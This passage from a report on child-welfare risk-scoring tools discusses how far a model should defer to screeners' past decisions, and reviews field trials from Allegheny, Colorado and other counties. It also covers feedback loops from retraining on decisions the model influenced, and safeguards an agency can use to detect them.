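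The two applications were diagnosis from chest X-rays with deep neural networks and object recognition in small photographs from the CIFAR collections. The table shows how much better the later adjustment did, averaged over five training runs.

| Class given extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Improvement in the value of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
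| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cat | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Training with the weights never did better on average, even on the objective it optimized. It affected final decisions less, and sometimes not at all, because many changes in a probability do not change the decision.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the task of learning how likely pneumonia is from the task of choosing a prediction that reflects the harm of each kind of error. The weights help with choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under the 99-to-1 weights is 99q/(99q + 1 − q), which is 0.92 when q is 10% and 0.99 when q is 50%. These predictions are so close that learning to tell the two patients apart barely reduces the training loss.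 The researchers note that weights could still help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

This finding does not apply directly to the choice between two labels. A neutral model of pneumonia provides the probability that the later adjustment needs, but a neutral model of removal does not separately estimate which families need services, and adjusting its scores cannot create that estimate. A developer who wants to set the degree of deference afterwards needs a second model, trained on human decisions or another outcome, and a way to combine the scores.

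The hybrid model is one such combination. It did worse than label amalgamation, which uses the human decisions during training, both in the simulated hospital and on the Allegheny data. When every expert turned away every woman, the hybrid's AUC fell to 0.539, even lower than amalgamation's.

The two findings are compatible because Autor and colleagues' weights change how much each error counts without adding information, while amalgamation changes labels that may be wrong. This suggests using training to correct labels that the agency has good reason to distrust, and deciding after training how to weigh the outcomes against each other. For example, a developer could train an outcome model and an amalgamated model, then average their scores with a weight that the agency can change without retraining. Neither study tested this design, so the developer would have to compare it with plain amalgamation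 on held-out cases.

### A checklist

1. Set the cut-off from the number of cases staff can handle, leaving out those that will go ahead whatever the score.
2. List every outcome that matters, including results for different groups, and set aside recent cases for a final test.
3. Have the people accountable for the decisions write down a floor, an exchange rate or a plan for expert review, along with how to count families with more than one outcome.
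4. Include a model with no deference among the settings.
5. Discard the settings that clearly lose on every outcome, and apply the rule to the rest on several paired splits.
6. Count how many selected cases change between settings, and have experts review a sample of them.
7. Test the chosen setting once on the cases set aside.

The right degree of deference is zero if any of these is true:

- The recorded outcome is all the agency cares about, and using past decisions does not improve precision on it.
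- Independent reviewers find that the experts' consistent decisions are wrong more often than the recorded label.
- More deference sharply changes the selection rates in line with a known prejudice, and the agency has no evidence that the change reflects need.
- The gain on other outcomes disappears in the final test.

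## Checking the setting once people use the model

Every test so far measures how well a setting ranks past cases. In use, a person sees the score and makes the decision, so the result also depends on when that person follows the score.

In a hypothetical set of 100 calls, a screener alone would decide 90 correctly and a model alone 80. The screener is unsure about 20 of the calls and gets 10 of those right, while the model gets 15 right. On the other 80 calls, the screener is always right and the model is right 65 times. The model's precision curve is the same however the screener uses it, but the number of correct decisions changes. The screener makes 80 correct decisions by following the model on every call, 90 by ignoring it, and 95 (80 + 15) by following it only when unsure.

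### What screeners did with real scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after Allegheny County launched its tool. Screeners investigated about 45% of referrals in both periods, but chose them differently. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the referrals that scored high enough for investigation by default, up from 58%.

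A technical fault then created an unplanned test. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. When the tool showed a score of 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, screeners investigated almost 60% of referrals, compared with about 30% of other referrals with the same displayed scores. More than half of the underscored referrals they investigated led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

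The staff could catch these errors because they still had the caller's account and the original records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors leave open whether staff hired later would do as well.

Screeners' discretion also affects racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with what the tool would have decided alone. They found that screeners reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its wrong decisions, according to a summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). But the county never intended the tool to work alone, so the comparison does not show whether introducing it helped or harmed Black families.

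*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions on 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, screeners were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points, mostly among high-scoring referrals. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48%. These estimates assume that the gaps would otherwise have stayed the same, and two of the three authors helped develop the tool.

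The strongest evidence that a score can help children comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran for 17 months with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random half or so of households they could consult a score from 1 to 20. They recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The researchers then checked hospital records from across the state:

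- An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).
- Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from a base of 0.17 per child (p = 0.068).
- The overall rate of investigation did not change.

The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. The share of children they investigated hardly varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. Notes from their meetings suggest that with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Evaluators who measured only how closely decisions followed scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

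The trial also shows why an agency needs outcomes from outside its own system. Repeat referrals fell by only 5%, which could easily be chance, so the agency's own data would have shown little of the improvement seen in the hospital records. The results on race are less certain because the sample included only 170 Black children. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, instead of far more often.

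In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County could see a risk score for 4,752 child referrals. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the highest-scoring children and reduced later referrals. The study found no evidence that access widened racial disparities.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, had no effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. This evidence is weaker than a trial's. After the launch, morning teams sent on 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but the earlier records did not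 show which session had handled each referral, so the researchers could not tell how much of that difference existed before the launch.

The tools in Allegheny, Colorado and the western county were trained on recorded outcomes such as removal, not on screeners' decisions. No field study has tested how people would respond to a more deferential score.

### The most accurate model and the best team

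If people follow a model only on some cases, its accuracy on the rest matters less. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, work this out for a person who either accepts a recommendation or does the task unaided at an extra cost. If a correct decision earns 1, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β),

where a is the person's accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task and β is the penalty for a mistake. For a = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.8. The person will redo any case below it, so the team benefits if the model sacrifices accuracy there to be right more often above it.

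On artificial data built to show the effect, a linear model trained to improve the team's results lost 16 percentage points of accuracy but raised the team's average utility by 0.165. On four real datasets, the gains ranged from about zero to 0.018. The most accurate model is not always the best partner, but the difference may be small. These calculations assume an ideally rational person who trusts the model's stated confidence.

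McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a related idea on people. Participants in an online experiment each made 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. They outperformed both unassisted people and every algorithm alone. In a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, people with an algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

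Their framework separates cases where a person would follow a recommendation from cases where the person would decide independently. The recommendation affects the result only in the first group, so a designer should learn where people make mistakes as well as how features relate to outcomes. The designer can find only some of those mistakes in a hotline's records because of selective labels.

### A prediction or silence where experts agree

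On the high-consistency set, experts may take a score that repeats their own view as independent confirmation. Screeners caught wrong scores during the Allegheny fault, but this is limited reassurance because they relied on records that were right. When all the screeners share a mistaken belief, a score that repeats it gives them no reason to recheck the case.

Withholding the score avoids this and may have a second benefit. Noti and Chen (2023), whom McLaughlin and Spiess cite, found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did receive. But if screeners learn that the tool goes blank only when colleagues nearly always agree, a blank may confirm their first impression. Also withholding scores on some randomly chosen calls would make a blank harder to interpret.

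A prediction is more useful to people who lack the experts' knowledge. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* notes that clinicians at a research hospital might easily dismiss a bad recommendation from a model trained only on outcomes, while clinicians elsewhere might not. The paper also warns that people may lose more trust in a tool when it contradicts them on cases they are sure about. If a removal model gives a low score to a call every screener would investigate, screeners could start to ignore it on harder calls too. Showing no score for such a call, or a score based on colleagues' decisions, avoids that conflict.

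For inexperienced screeners, a hotline could replace the score on these calls with a statement such as "screeners investigated 95% of similar past calls". This would tell them what screeners usually decide without presenting it as separate evidence of risk. The hotline could show experienced screeners neither the score nor the statement. Nobody has compared these displays at a hotline, so an agency should assign them at random for a trial period and check how often screeners depart from the usual decision, and whether they are right to.

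### How scores get into the training data

After launch, the human decision D partly reflects the model's score. If the agency retrains the model on these decisions, the agency can mistake compliance with the model for agreement among experts.

Suppose screeners used to investigate 80 of every 100 calls of a certain kind. The new model gives these calls high scores, and screeners now follow the score and investigate 16 of the 20 they would have turned away, bringing the total to 96. With δ at 0.05, the calls can now enter the high-consistency set, although nobody's independent judgment has changed. Retraining then labels the investigated calls 1 and pushes their scores even higher.

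The influence conditions do not prevent this. They can detect when one screener's habits drive a prediction, but the score affects every screener at once, so the screeners' influence looks broad and well aligned.

Low scores can also lead an agency to investigate fewer calls, which makes it harder to find out whether the scores are too low. If investigations of one type of call fall from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100, the agency loses most of the outcomes that could have shown the scores were too low.

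In Allegheny, the problem seems real but limited. Screeners investigated 71% of the highest-scoring referrals after launch, up from 58%, but still left 29% uninvestigated. Rittenhouse and her co-authors also found that racial gaps in screening varied less between workers after the launch. Workers may have judged referrals better or simply relied on the same score, and training a decision model on the later records would not show which.

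Scores can influence outcomes too. Allegheny's investigators work in separate offices and do not see the score, so it does not directly influence the removal and services records. In Northampton County, access to the score increased placements and services for the highest-scoring children. A precision curve drawn from such records would make a model look better partly because its scores had helped cause the outcomes.

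### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to keep the decisions made before launch as a separate dataset and use only those to estimate where experts agree. These decisions go out of date, however. A 2014 amendment to Pennsylvania law widened the definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it, so Allegheny's decisions from 2010 to 2014 largely reflect the older rules.

To get decisions that the current score has not influenced, the agency can have screeners record a provisional decision, and perhaps a rating of concern, before the score appears. The agency can then also count how often the score changes a decision. This extra step takes time on every call, and screeners may become attached to their first answer. Years of using the tool may also shape how screeners think even before they see the score. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that workers changed how they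 handled families without a score, but their estimates were imprecise.

Withholding the score on a random sample of calls also provides a comparison group. The agency should randomise by household, as the Colorado trial did, so that a family reported several times stays in the same group. It should still calculate and store the hidden scores so that it can compare similar calls with and without the score displayed.

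The agency should also store every score as the screener saw it and regularly recalculate a sample. In Allegheny, comparing displayed and recalculated scores showed how far the faulty inputs had shifted the scores. Screeners also need continued access to the original records, because a score may be based on faulty inputs.

None of this shows what happened to the families nobody investigated, so the agency needs to repeat the random follow-up of turned-away calls every year. If it turns away 5,000 calls, follows up 100 of them and finds 6 children in need, it would estimate that it missed 300 children, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 630.

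### When to change the degree of deference

Provisional decisions are the most direct check on the high-consistency set. Suppose screeners investigated 96% of one kind of call before launch. For 400 recent calls of that kind, their final decisions still send 384 (96%) to investigation, but their provisional decisions would have sent only 340 (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 89%). Screeners agree less about these calls than their final decisions suggest, so calls of this kind should be removed from the set.

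| What the agency finds | What it should consider |
|---|---|
| Provisional decisions on high-consistency calls are no longer near-unanimous | Less deference on those calls |
| The random follow-up finds substantial harm among calls that rank low because of past decisions | Less deference, and a review of the shared belief |
| Selection of one group rises, but outside evidence of need in that group does not | Less deference until independent reviewers have examined the cases |
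| Services rise among selected families, but reviewers find no greater need | Less deference, because the gain may only be agreement among staff |
| Screeners consistently want to investigate a kind of call that scores low, and reviewers find that the families need help | More deference on those calls |
| Screeners override scores because of what callers say, and are usually right | The same deference in training, but more room for the person to decide |
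| Decisions and outcomes are the same with and without the score | A different display, or no tool |

A high override rate alone does not justify more deference. When the inputs to the Allegheny model were faulty, screeners were often right to override low scores, and the remedy was to repair the inputs. Sometimes the label is the problem, as when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services predicted repeat referrals. Giving past decisions more weight would fix this only indirectly.

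Before looking at the results, the agency should decide how large a change will trigger a review. It should also keep measuring after the first few months, since the effects in the western county faded. Before switching, it can score live calls under both the old and new settings while showing screeners only the old score. Reviewers can then examine the calls on which the two settings disagree.
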